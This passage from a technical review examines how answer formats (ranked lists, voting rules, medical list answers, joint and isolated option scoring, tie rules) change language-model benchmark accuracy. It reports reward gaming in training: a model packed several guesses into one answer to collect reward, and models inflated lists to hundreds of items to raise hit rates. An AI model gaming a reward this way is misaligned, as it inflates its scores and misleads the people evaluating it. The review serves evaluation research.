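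GPT-4o's poor result could come entirely from pairs that do not affect accuracy, because three of the six pairs in each question contain only wrong options. A model that always preferred the gold answer and guessed between wrong options would score 75%. If it instead chose between wrong options purely by position, it would score 50%. A reversal can change first place only when the pair includes the top option, and the published scores do not separate those pairs from the rest.

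**Transitivity** fails when preferences form a cycle. The scores are high, between 89.1% and 96.9%, but the test can miss position bias because Zhao and colleagues scored the two display orders separately. A model that always picked the first option shown would produce a perfectly transitive order in each. A cycle among the three lower options doesn't affect which option is first, but a cycle that includes the top option leaves no clear winner. Neither cycle can appear in a single written list, because four different labels always form an order, and the label the model writes first counts as its top choice even when its preferences conflict.

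Newer models also produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items. Two of the four tasks had factual answers: which city has the larger population, and which isotope has the longer half-life. One ordering plus random noise could not explain the choices, even with the wording and display order held fixed. A mixture of several orderings often predicted them better. The number of orderings needed varied greatly. For city populations, it was about three for Qwen 2.5 14B and one for Gemma 4 31B. If a model does switch between orderings, it could easily use different ones for two prompts.

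Under **independence from irrelevant alternatives**, the ranking version of Luce's axiom, adding or removing an option should not reorder the others. Zhao and colleagues removed one option, asked for a ranking of the remaining three, and compared it with the original list minus that option. Similarity was 66.3% to 81.3% when they removed a random wrong option and 49.7% to 65.9% when they removed the gold answer.

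These scores are hard to interpret because every model scored below chance once the gold answer was removed. Under the paper's similarity formula, two random orders of three options would average at least 67%. Something other than reordering probably lowered the scores, such as unreadable lists or mismatched labels. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative. Without the gold answer, the models had only wrong options to sort, and their order was less stable. That instability affects the lower places but not first-place accuracy in the full question.

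**Reversibility** means that a ranking from worst to best should be the exact reverse of a ranking from best to worst. This was the models' clearest failure. The share of cases in which the two full rankings were exact reverses ranged from 28.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44.6% for GPT-4o.

When the list was written worst-first, Llama-3-70B's top option changed on 26.6% of the questions, and even GPT-4o's changed on 14.6%. The best option comes last in such a list, so it is whichever label remains after three eliminations, and a mistake in any of them can displace it. For each model, the share of questions with the same top option is within about 2 percentage points of its ordinary first-place accuracy. That would make sense if the models kept the same top option mainly on questions they could answer, but this can't be confirmed from the totals.

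The models also have some repeatable order for the options they consider unlikely. When the first two places matched, the last two matched in 69% to 76% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. However, the MMLU hit rates suggest that this part of the list contains almost no information about the gold answer.

A model that followed Plackett-Luce exactly would also fail this test if it sampled at random. To agree with the original on every pair, it would have to eliminate each option with probability inversely proportional to its weight. In the capital-city example, Canberra would then be the last option left with probability 0.56, whereas it would come first in an ordinary list with probability 0.50. But both procedures give the same order at temperature zero, so random sampling cannot explain the mismatches that Zhao and colleagues found.

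### Combining several ranked lists

One way to deal with an unstable ordering is to sample several answers and let them vote. The usual method, self-consistency, has the model reason through the question several times and takes the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues had each response end in a ranking instead, and combined the rankings by three rules:

- Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first places, moves those votes to the next option on each list, and repeats until one option has more than half.
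- Borda count gives an option *m* points for first place among *m* options, *m* − 1 for second, and so on down to 1.
- Mean reciprocal rank voting picks the option with the highest mean reciprocal rank across the lists.

Wang and colleagues illustrate instant-runoff voting with eight lists: three of "a, b, c", two of "b, c, a" and three of "c, a, b". The other rules give different results for the same lists.

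| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places only | 3 | 2 | 3 | Tie |
| Instant-runoff, after removing b | 3 | – | 5 | c |
| Borda count | 17 | 15 | 16 | a |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.646 | 0.563 | 0.625 | a |

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on three multiple-choice and three open-ended datasets, sampling eight responses per question at a temperature of 0.7. Mean reciprocal rank voting beat majority voting for every model when results were averaged over the six datasets. The gain was 1.4 to 5.0 points for the eight small open models, 5.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.4 for GPT-4 Turbo.

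The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 13.2 points on unscrambling words and 10.8 on questions about dates, but only 1.4 to 1.7 on each multiple-choice set. Llama-3-8B gained 8.3 points on AQUA-RAT, but that is a set of only 254 algebra problems, so the gain amounts to 21 questions. On the two larger multiple-choice sets it gained about 0.7 points. Part of the benefit comes from breaking ties. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, majority voting tied on 5.1% of the questions and mean reciprocal rank voting on 2.3%.

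Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B without voting by taking the top option from a single ranked list. Compared with asking for one answer, this gave no reliable improvement on the two datasets they checked, and it did worse on WikiData, a set of open-ended factual questions. They conclude that the benefit of ranked voting comes from the voting. But the ranked vote and the majority vote used responses to different prompts, so the prompt may also have contributed. On WikiData, ranked voting beat majority voting even when each list contained just one answer.

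Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in their companion experiment by counting the same ten ranked ballots in several ways. On MMLU, the rules that use the lower places scored within 0.6 points of a simple count of first places for all eight models, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the lower places of a four-option list add almost nothing to the vote. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options, Borda count scored 2.0 points higher than the first-place count for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.6 points lower for GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

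Repeated sampling helped some models much more than others. Counting only the first places on ten ballots, rather than using one ballot drawn at random, raised GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU from 75.6% to 82.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 60.8% to 65.9%. Llama-3-70B and the two large Qwen models gained at most 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues ran the OpenAI models at a temperature of 1 and the others at 0.7, which may explain some of the difference. For the GPT models, at least, the first label often changed between samples of the same ranking prompt.

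## Ranked lists on open-ended medical questions

On MMLU, a model ranks four options that the prompt supplies. On open-ended questions, it has to come up with the candidates itself and decide how many to list, which makes a ranked list harder to compare with a single answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues studied such lists on medical questions in *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (September 2025), which they revised in January 2026 as *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*. In the first version, 13 of the 15 models included the correct answer somewhere in the list more often than they gave it as a single answer. But the published averages imply that for ten of the 15, the first listed item was correct less often than the single answer.

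### From multiple choice to open questions

The study starts from four multiple-choice benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, the text questions of MedXpertQA and the health questions of MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini received each question with its options and gold answer, and classified it by whether an informed person could answer it without the options. If so, the model rewrote the question to stand alone and keep the same answer. For example, "Which of the following structures is part of the small intestine?" has several correct answers without its options, so it would need to be made more specific or dropped. The conversion kept 6,235 of 10,691 questions, so the multiple-choice and open-ended scores come from different sets of questions.

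Each model then answered in three formats at temperature zero: a lettered option, one short answer to the open question, and a list of "all possible answers" to the open question, ranked from most to least likely. The list prompt showed the layout with two dummy lines and set no maximum length.

Medical terms have many synonyms, so exact text matching misses most correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's short answers matched the gold answer exactly on 10.9% of questions, while GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, accepted 49.2%. The open-ended results below use the judge's verdicts. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for six of the models, in per cent except for the last column. MedGemma and AlphaMed are medical models, and AlphaMed is Qwen2.5-7B with further training.

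| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | List accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank | First-place accuracy (calculated range) | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 49.2 | 68.5 | 58.9 | 49.2 to 58.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.7 | 47.0 | 61.7 | 53.8 | 45.9 to 53.8 | 3.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.0 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 43.3 | 35.9 to 43.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 45.3 | 52.8 | 43.4 | 34.0 to 43.4 | 3.1 |
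| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 26.2 to 33.1 | 2.4 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 9.3 to 14.3 | 2.6 |

The multiple-choice scores may be unreliable. On MedMCQA, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 18.8% there and 94.3% on MedQA. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain that gap, so a faulty answer key or extractor seems likely. The conversion also kept only 35% of MedMCQA's questions, compared with 85% to 97% for the other benchmarks, which would make sense if GPT-4.1 mini judged many of the listed answers to be wrong.

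Taveekitworachai and colleagues report that seven of the 15 models did better with short answers than with multiple choice by more than 3 points, but without MedMCQA, only the three Qwen2.5 models do. One of those, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 18.0% on MedQA's multiple-choice questions but 49.1% when prompted to reason first, so its low score probably reflects how it answered rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Large models still do better with multiple choice when MedMCQA is excluded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scores 72.0% with options and 50.7% with short answers. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) also finds that medical multiple-choice benchmarks overrate large models and underrate small ones. Some of the models it tested scored above 50% even with the questions hidden, using only cues in the options.

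### How often the first item was correct

List accuracy counts a response as correct if the gold answer appears anywhere in the list. It is a hit rate at *N*, where *N* is the length of the list the model gives for each question. If the gold answer is bronchitis and the model writes "pneumonia, asthma, bronchitis", the list is correct, although the first answer alone would be wrong. Comparing list accuracy with short-answer accuracy therefore compares about three attempts with one.

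Taveekitworachai and colleagues don't report first-place accuracy, but their figures limit what it can be. Call it *F*, the list accuracy *L* and the mean reciprocal rank *M*. A question with the gold answer first adds 1 to the total behind *M*. A question with the gold answer lower in the list adds at most 1/2, and the share of such questions is *L* − *F*. So *M* is at least *F* and at most *F* + (*L* − *F*)/2, which gives

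2*M* − *L* ≤ *F* ≤ *M*.

For Qwen2.5-7B, *F* is at most 33.1%, about 10 points below its short-answer accuracy of 43.2%. This limit is loose because it assumes that correct answers below first place are so far down the list that they add nothing. If all the model's lists had at most five items, the limit would be about 31%.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lower limit is 2 × 58.85 − 68.46 = 49.24%, almost the same as its short-answer accuracy of 49.20%. Averaging the paper's separate results for each benchmark gives a slightly lower limit of 49.0%. So ranking barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy, if at all, and may have raised it by up to about 10 points.

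These ranges are calculated from the paper's averages; the paper does not report them. The calculation requires *L* and *M* to come from the same verdicts on the same questions. They do, because the judge returned the position of the first matching item, and a match at any position counted towards list accuracy. The limits still hold after averaging over benchmarks because they are simple sums and differences. By the same calculation, first-place accuracy is below short-answer accuracy for ten of the 15 models. It is clearly higher only for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model whose short answers scored just 3.8%. For the other four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the calculation does not show which accuracy is higher.

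The averages also hide opposite effects on different benchmarks. All figures in the next table are in per cent.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, short answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first place | Qwen2.5-7B, short answer | Qwen2.5-7B, first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 54.7 | 63.3 to 70.9 | 45.9 | 31.8 to 40.4 |
| MedMCQA | 44.8 | 28.8 to 38.6 | 43.4 | 20.7 to 24.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 44.5 | 44.6 to 55.9 | 35.1 | 16.0 to 23.4 |
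| MMLU-Pro health | 52.7 | 59.4 to 67.9 | 48.4 | 37.3 to 45.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B did worse with lists on all four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better by at least 8.5 points on MedQA and 6.6 on the MMLU-Pro questions, but worse by at least 6.2 on MedMCQA, the benchmark with the suspicious multiple-choice scores. With MedMCQA excluded, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-place accuracy averaged at least 55.7%, compared with 50.7% for its short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini also did better with lists on the remaining benchmarks, as did HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, whose short answers were very poor. Seven models, all open-weight and most of them small, still did worse with lists, and the comparison was inconclusive for three others.

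That resembles the MMLU format test, where GPT-4o gained from ranking and the other four models lost. It isn't a clean replication, though, because the models also wrote much less before answering when they produced lists. Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 146 tokens for a short answer and 27 for a whole list, which leaves almost no room for written reasoning. When the prompt asked for reasoning in both formats, Qwen2.5-14B wrote 213 tokens for short answers and 163 for lists. Its first-place accuracy on lists was still at most 42.6%, against 47.8% for short answers, so the loss remained when the lengths were closer.

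The judge also followed different rules for lists and short answers. It had to reject lists that gave medically contradictory answers at different ranks, or whose lower items looked deliberately bad to flatter the first, so a correct first item could be counted as wrong. For short answers, it had to reject responses that named several possibilities, which could penalise a model for hedging. Applying the same rules to the short answer and to the first list item alone would show how much of the difference is due to the format.

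### Training on one format

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on each format separately, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct responses from a larger Qwen model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it writes its own responses and receives a reward for good ones. The table shows results for the untrained model and six trained versions. All values are percentages except those in the last column.

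| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | List accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 2.4 |
| Supervised, multiple choice | 39.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 | 39.7 | 141.7 |
| Supervised, short answer | 37.7 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 38.9 | 13.9 |
| Supervised, list | 10.7 | 1.2 | 48.9 | 41.9 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
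| Reinforcement, short answer | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement, list | 20.5 | 30.4 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 4.5 |

The model trained on example lists kept writing lists when the prompt asked for something else, so the extractor found no valid answer. Its short-answer accuracy fell from 43.2% to 1.2%. This drop did not reflect a loss of medical knowledge, because its lists improved. The first answer in its lists was correct at least 34.8% of the time, compared with at most 33.1% for the untrained model.

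Reinforcement on short answers failed for another reason. The reward program checked only whether the gold answer appeared somewhere in the response, so the model learned to put several guesses in the space for one answer. These responses earned reward in training, but the judge rejected them in the final test. The model also often put several answers in a single list item, and list accuracy fell to 3.6%.

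Reinforcement learning on lists reduced accuracy on the other formats less than supervised training on lists did. For the version in the table, the reward was the reciprocal of the rank at which a judge model found the gold answer, and short-answer accuracy still fell by 13 points. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 mini as the judge during training brought short-answer accuracy back up to 43.2% and left list accuracy almost unchanged at 59.3%. Small changes to the training prompt mattered just as much. When the short-answer training prompt no longer asked for reasoning, list accuracy after training was 49.9% instead of 3.6%.

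The two versions of the paper draw opposite conclusions from the training experiments. The first describes reinforcement fine-tuning as more robust across formats. In the revision, Taveekitworachai and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning is more stable and that reinforcement fine-tuning is often more brittle and depends heavily on the reward. The first version's figures fit the revised conclusion better for two of the three formats. Models trained on multiple choice or short answers scored higher in every accuracy column after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement did clearly better only for models trained on lists. The revision also reports that format robustness, the ability to give correct answers reliably in all the requested formats, ranged from 35% to 100% across 15 models.

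Training on mixed formats avoided the worst failures. A model trained with reinforcement learning on both multiple-choice questions and lists scored 40.0% on multiple choice, 47.9% on short answers and 57.3% on lists, with about five items per list.

### Longer lists, higher hit rates

Adding items to a list can never lower list accuracy, and a correct answer in tenth place still earns 0.1 under mean reciprocal rank. A reward based on either measure therefore encourages longer lists.

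Taveekitworachai and colleagues saw this most clearly with Qwen3-4B, a small general model. After reinforcement learning with list accuracy as the reward, its list accuracy rose from 53.0% to 71.6%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.5%. They describe it as competitive with the larger model. But its lists averaged 801 items, and its mean reciprocal rank rose only from 40.5% to 40.6%. Its first item was correct on at most 40.6% of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was correct on about 49% or more.

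Responses from the trained Qwen3-4B averaged 7,929 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, so most lists probably ended only because they reached the limit. Much of the text was repetition, which cannot add hits. Very long lists also appeared without any reward for length. MedGemma-4B averaged 95 items as released, and Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 2.4 items to 186 when the prompt asked it to reason first. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that a model stuck in repetition becomes less likely to produce the token that ends its response.

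As a remedy, they multiplied the reward by a length penalty,

max(0, 1 − λ(*K* − 1)),

where *K* is the number of items and λ sets the strength. With λ at 0.3, a second item cuts the reward for a correct list by 30%, and a fifth removes it entirely. For m1, another medical model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty cut the average list from 773 items to 1.2. List accuracy halved, from 66.3% to 33.2%, but mean reciprocal rank fell only from 37.1% to 32.2%. Most of the lost hits had therefore come from low places in the list.

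A short calculation shows why the lists shrank so far. Suppose the reward is the reciprocal rank times this penalty, and the model's best two answers have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being correct. Listing one answer earns *p*₁ on average, and listing both earns (1 − λ)(*p*₁ + *p*₂/2). The second answer is worth adding only if

*p*₂ > 2λ*p*₁ / (1 − λ).

With λ at 0.1, a second answer is worth listing only if it is at least 22% as likely as the first. At 0.3 it must be at least 86% as likely, and at 0.5 at least twice as likely, which is impossible if the more likely answer comes first. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, its lists averaged 1.52, 1.16 and 1.01 items at these three settings. With a strong penalty, then, the model almost always gives a single answer. For evaluation, a simpler solution is to fix *N* in advance and ignore every item after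 the *N*th.

### When several answers are valid

A doctor may have good reason to consider several diagnoses, but the benchmarks accept only one answer as correct. Taveekitworachai and colleagues therefore rescored the ranked lists that the reinforcement-trained model in the table above gave for 1,149 MedQA questions. They used a simple text match, instead of the judge, to compare these lists with the valid answers that medical experts had listed for an earlier study of Gemini models.

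Under the original key, 233 lists contained the gold answer. Another 43 contained a different answer that the experts considered valid, and counting these as correct raised list accuracy from 20.3% to 24.0%. Some apparent errors were disagreements with the answer key. Exact matching probably also missed valid answers that were worded differently.

Of the 233 lists, 133 contained every answer that the experts would have accepted, but 78 of those 133 lists were for questions with only one valid answer. The other 155 questions must have had more than one, and the model listed all the valid answers for only 55 of them (35%), even though it had been trained to write lists.

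## How a model scores options, and what ties do to accuracy

When a model ranks the options, it writes its top choice first. With cardinal scoring, it gives each option a number, and the evaluator's program picks the highest after the model has finished. The last number written can therefore still decide the answer, and two options can share the top score. Hanna and Feng, who published the most detailed figures on this, found such ties on 6% of MMLU questions for one model and 27% for another.

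### Scoring all the options in one response

In joint scoring, the model writes the numbers one at a time, usually in the order of the options. The program then extracts them, discards any that break the rules, and takes the highest, applying a tie rule if needed. *Check The Scoreboard* prompts the model for the weights first and an explanation second, so a model that does not reason beforehand writes its numbers before any argument for them.

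When the weights must add up to 1, early numbers limit later ones. In the question about Australia's capital again, if the model gives Melbourne 0.6 before scoring Canberra, at most 0.4 remains for the other three cities, and Canberra can no longer win. The first three weights determine the last, so after 0.30, 0.45 and 0.05, it has to be 0.20. Scores out of 100 with no fixed total don't have this restriction, but the first number might still serve as a reference point for the rest. Either effect could make accuracy depend on which option the model scores first, though this is only a hypothesis. A direct test would keep the displayed order of the options fixed and change the order in which the model scores them.

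Joint scores depend on order even when the model writes no numbers. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had models grade up to 20 search passages in one prompt. They supplied an answer form with a placeholder for each grade and read the model's probabilities for grades 0 to 3 at each placeholder. No grade could influence a later one, yet reordering the passages still changed the scores. For five trained scorers with almost equal ranking quality, the sets of passages above a cutoff overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 between orders, where 1 means identical sets. So when written scores change with option order, the numbers already written are not necessarily the cause.

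Joint scoring can still be nearly as accurate as giving one answer. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had eight models reason about a question and then list the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. They counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Compared with reasoning followed by a single answer, this changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.8 percentage points in 24 comparisons on MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA, with an average loss of 0.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 went from 80.8% to 80.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 77.0% to 78.8%. Zhao and colleagues measured much larger losses from scoring on MMLU, 3 to 8 points for four of their five models. Wang, Ma and Liu's models were stronger and reasoned first, and either difference could explain the better result.

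The fixed total seems to help. When Qwen3-4B scored every option on MMLU-Pro, it answered 70.7% of questions correctly if the probabilities had to add up to 1 and 69.5% if they didn't. Its accuracy was 72.0% when it gave a single answer, 71.6% when it scored its two best guesses and 71.2% when it scored four. GPT-4.1's average over the three benchmarks fell from 71.4% to 69.7% when Wang, Ma and Liu dropped the fixed total. One possible reason is that, without a fixed total, a model can give several options the same high score, such as 90. They don't report how often ties occurred in this test. But they noticed that a small model they had trained often gave several candidates the same probability, and they suggest this as a reason for its lower accuracy on a set of diagnosis cases.

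Joint scoring works less well when the model must supply the candidate answers itself and only one line of reasoning leads to an answer. On a set of olympiad problems, mostly in mathematics, Qwen3-4B got 73.4% right when it gave one answer and its confidence in it, and 67.0% when it spread probabilities over several answers. Further training on mathematics removed this drop in accuracy.

Some models also fail to produce usable numbers. In *Check The Scoreboard*, Llama 3.1 70B was 75.4% accurate on MMLU under single selection, but the weights it assigned to the answer options scored only 0.002 out of a possible 1. Equal weights on all four options would have scored higher, so most of its responses were probably unreadable.

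### Scoring each option in a separate request

Hanna and Feng had each model score one option at a time from 0 to 100, so a four-option question took four requests instead of one. They tested four models at temperature zero. The questions were 1,140 from MMLU, with 20 drawn at random from each subject, and all 1,172 test questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science benchmark.

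The table compares the result with single selection. The first three columns of figures are in per cent or percentage points, and the last two count the questions on which the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Model and benchmark | Single selection | Isolated scoring | Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU | 81.8 | 82.5 | +0.7 | 96 | 104 |
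| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU | 84.5 | 85.9 | +1.4 | 84 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 74.3 | 67.5 | −6.8 | 194 | 117 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 59.1 | 55.9 | −3.2 | 223 | 186 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ARC | 95.8 | 93.9 | −2.0 | 49 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ARC | 94.5 | 95.1 | +0.5 | 28 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 89.4 | 84.1 | −5.3 | 124 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 77.2 | 71.5 | −5.7 | 184 | 117 |

Accuracy rose in three of the eight cases, but all three gains are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's two losses and Llama's loss on ARC remain significant after correcting for the 36 comparisons that Hanna and Feng ran on each benchmark.

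The last two columns give the counts missing from the format test by Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4.1 mini gained a net 8 questions on MMLU, but 200 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Llama lost a net 37 questions, and 409 of its answers changed in this way, more than a third of the total.

The two prompts differ in more than format, because the isolated prompt asked for a brief analysis before the score and the single-selection prompt asked for only the letter. When the models reasoned before choosing, they were more accurate on MMLU than with isolated scoring in all four cases, by 0.9 to 9.7 points. Claude's net gain of 16 questions on MMLU may also be an artefact, because 35 of its single-selection responses were unscored. More generally, *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) reports that studies comparing independent scoring with methods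 that consider several candidates often also change the prompt, the way of reading the score and the order of the candidates.

Qwen's loss also depends on how the model is run. On the researchers' own machines, a compressed version of Qwen scored 62.8% on MMLU with isolated scoring, 4.7 points less than through the hosted service. A majority vote over four single selections had nearly the same accuracy both ways, at 75.2% hosted and 75.5% local.

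*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) provides related evidence from decision models, which return a probability for each supplied option instead of text. It tested three of these models on three datasets where a question can have several correct options. In eight of the nine combinations, the models were less likely to select exactly the right set when asked a separate yes/no question about each option than when a cutoff was applied to the joint probabilities. These tasks differ from picking one answer, but the models again did worse when they judged each option separately.

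### Round numbers and tied scores

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole numbers, but models use few of them. At least 99% of the valid scores from GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen and Llama were multiples of 5, of which there are 21. About 91% of Llama's were multiples of 10, of which there are 11. Claude used finer scores. Only 33% to 39% of them were multiples of 5, and almost none were multiples of 10.

Newer models also rely on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. The models rated their confidence in one answer rather than scoring every option, so these results don't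 give a tie rate. Still, a model that mostly uses three numbers will probably often give two plausible options the same score.

A finer scale is unlikely to solve this. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, in every model they tested. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than either. The scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, the same as the number of multiples of 5 from 0 to 100.

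The next table shows the percentage of all questions on which isolated scoring produced ties. A tie affects accuracy only if it includes the gold answer, because when only wrong options share the top score, the model gets the question wrong under any tie-breaking rule.

| Model and benchmark | Tie for the top score | Gold answer in the tie | Gold answer alone at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU | 14.9 | 12.7 | 77.4 |
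| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU | 6.2 | 4.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 22.7 | 18.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 26.7 | 21.2 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ARC | 6.1 | 5.7 | 91.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ARC | 3.1 | 2.8 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.0 | 11.2 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 18.2 | 15.4 | 65.5 |

Weaker models tie more often, and all the models tie more often on the harder benchmark. Rounding also seems to affect how often a model ties. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude have similar accuracy on MMLU, but GPT-4.1 mini, which gives coarser scores, tied more than twice as often. With only four models, this is suggestive at best.

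Ties also occur more often on questions that are hard for the model. Accuracy was 31% to 56% on questions with a tie and 64% to 97% on the rest. The model would probably have answered many of the tied questions incorrectly under single selection too.

### One tied question under three rules

Another invented question is "Which is the largest moon in the Solar System?" The options are (A) Titan, (B) Europa, (C) Ganymede and (D) Callisto, and the gold answer is C. Suppose isolated scoring gives Titan, Ganymede and Callisto 85 each, and Europa 15.

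| Tie rule | What happens | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First in printed order | Titan wins because it is option A | 0 |
| Fixed code for each option | Ganymede wins if it happens to have the lowest code | 1 |
| Exact average over random choices | Ganymede is one of three tied options | 1/3 |

The first rule is easy to apply by accident, because common programming functions for finding a maximum return the first of any tied values. It also makes the result depend on option order again, which isolated scoring was meant to prevent.

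Hanna and Feng used the second kind of rule, breaking ties with a code computed from the question, the method, a fixed seed number and the set of tied options. Each question is still scored all or nothing, and a different seed might have selected Titan. The third rule avoids that luck by giving fractional credit, but it doesn't produce an answer for a system that has to act on one.

The choice of tie rule could in principle change the measured accuracy a great deal. Qwen gave the gold answer the top score alone on 679 MMLU questions and a shared top score on another 214. Its accuracy would be 59.6% if every tie counted as wrong and 78.3% if every tie counted as correct. For Llama the range is 47.0% to 68.3%. Adding the last two columns of the tie table gives the upper limit for each of the other cases. In all eight cases, the single-selection accuracy lies inside the range, so an extreme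 enough tie rule could turn any gain into a loss or any loss into a gain.

Choosing at random among tied options would not come close to those extremes. At least two options share the top score in a tie, so a random choice picks the gold answer at most half the time. Qwen's expected accuracy on MMLU is then at most 68.9%, still more than 5 points below its 74.3% under single selection. By the same calculation, all five losses remain, although Llama's loss on MMLU could shrink to 1.5 points. Claude's gain on ARC was partly luck, because the gold answer was picked in more than half of Claude's ties there. With random choice, the expected gain would be at most 0.2 points.

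The codes used by Hanna and Feng behaved much like a random choice for Qwen on MMLU. The gold answer won 91 of the 214 ties, or 43%, which is plausible if most ties involved two options and some involved three or four. With that many ties, luck would usually change accuracy by no more than 1.3 points in either direction. A fair tie rule therefore adds some noise on a benchmark of this size, but a rule that favours certain positions is the greater danger.

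Equal scores are sometimes correct. If a question listed the same option twice, a consistent scorer would give both copies the same score. Isolated scoring at temperature zero should do this, since the two requests are identical. Joint scoring can give the copies different scores. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* found that decision models gave identical copies of a correct option different probabilities, and that the difference depended partly on position.

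### Wrong options with higher scores

In most of the two weakest models' errors, a wrong option scored strictly higher than the gold answer. This happened in 247 of Qwen's 370 errors on MMLU, and the other 123 were ties that the gold answer lost. For Llama, 141 of 503 errors were lost ties. Hanna and Feng put the share of errors in which a wrong option scored higher at about two thirds for both models.

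Llama also scored the options close together. On MMLU, the median gap between its two highest scores was 13 points, compared with 75 for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama's median difference between the gold answer and the best-scoring wrong option was zero, so it scored the gold answer above every wrong option on no more than about half the questions.

A likely reason is that the model cannot compare a plausible wrong answer with the right one. Hanna and Feng did not test this directly. A direct test would require scoring the options both separately and together, with the same wording and amount of reasoning.

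### Options that refer to other options

Options such as "all of the above" and "none of the above" make no sense in isolation, and they also make the options they refer to harder to score correctly. If a question asks which animals are mammals and lists whales, bats, dogs and "all of the above", then "whales" looks correct on its own and may get a high score, although the keyed answer is "all of the above".

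Of the 1,140 MMLU questions, 78 contained an option of this kind. Accuracy on them, in per cent, was as follows.

| Model | Single selection | Isolated scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.6 | 53.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7 | 46.2 |

These questions make up 7% of the sample, but they lower the overall results for isolated scoring. On the other 1,062 questions, isolated scoring beat single selection by 2.4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 3.2 for Claude, compared with 0.7 and 1.4 on the full set. Qwen still lost 5.8 points and Llama 2.6, so options of this kind explain only a small part of their losses. ARC has 15 such questions, and only Llama did worse on them with isolated scoring.

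The same questions can falsely suggest position bias. With isolated scoring, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 77.4% when the gold answer was option D and between 83.5% and 86.6% when it was A, B or C, even though the requests didn't show the options' positions. Accuracy was lower for D because "all of the above" usually comes last. It or a similar option was the gold answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of those it was option D. Without the 41 questions, accuracy on questions whose gold answer is D rises to 82.6%.

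To use isolated scoring, an evaluator can remove these questions or rewrite them, for instance by replacing "all of the above" with the full list. Removing them changes the benchmark, so single-selection accuracy has to be measured on the same reduced set.

### An earlier test with five-point ratings

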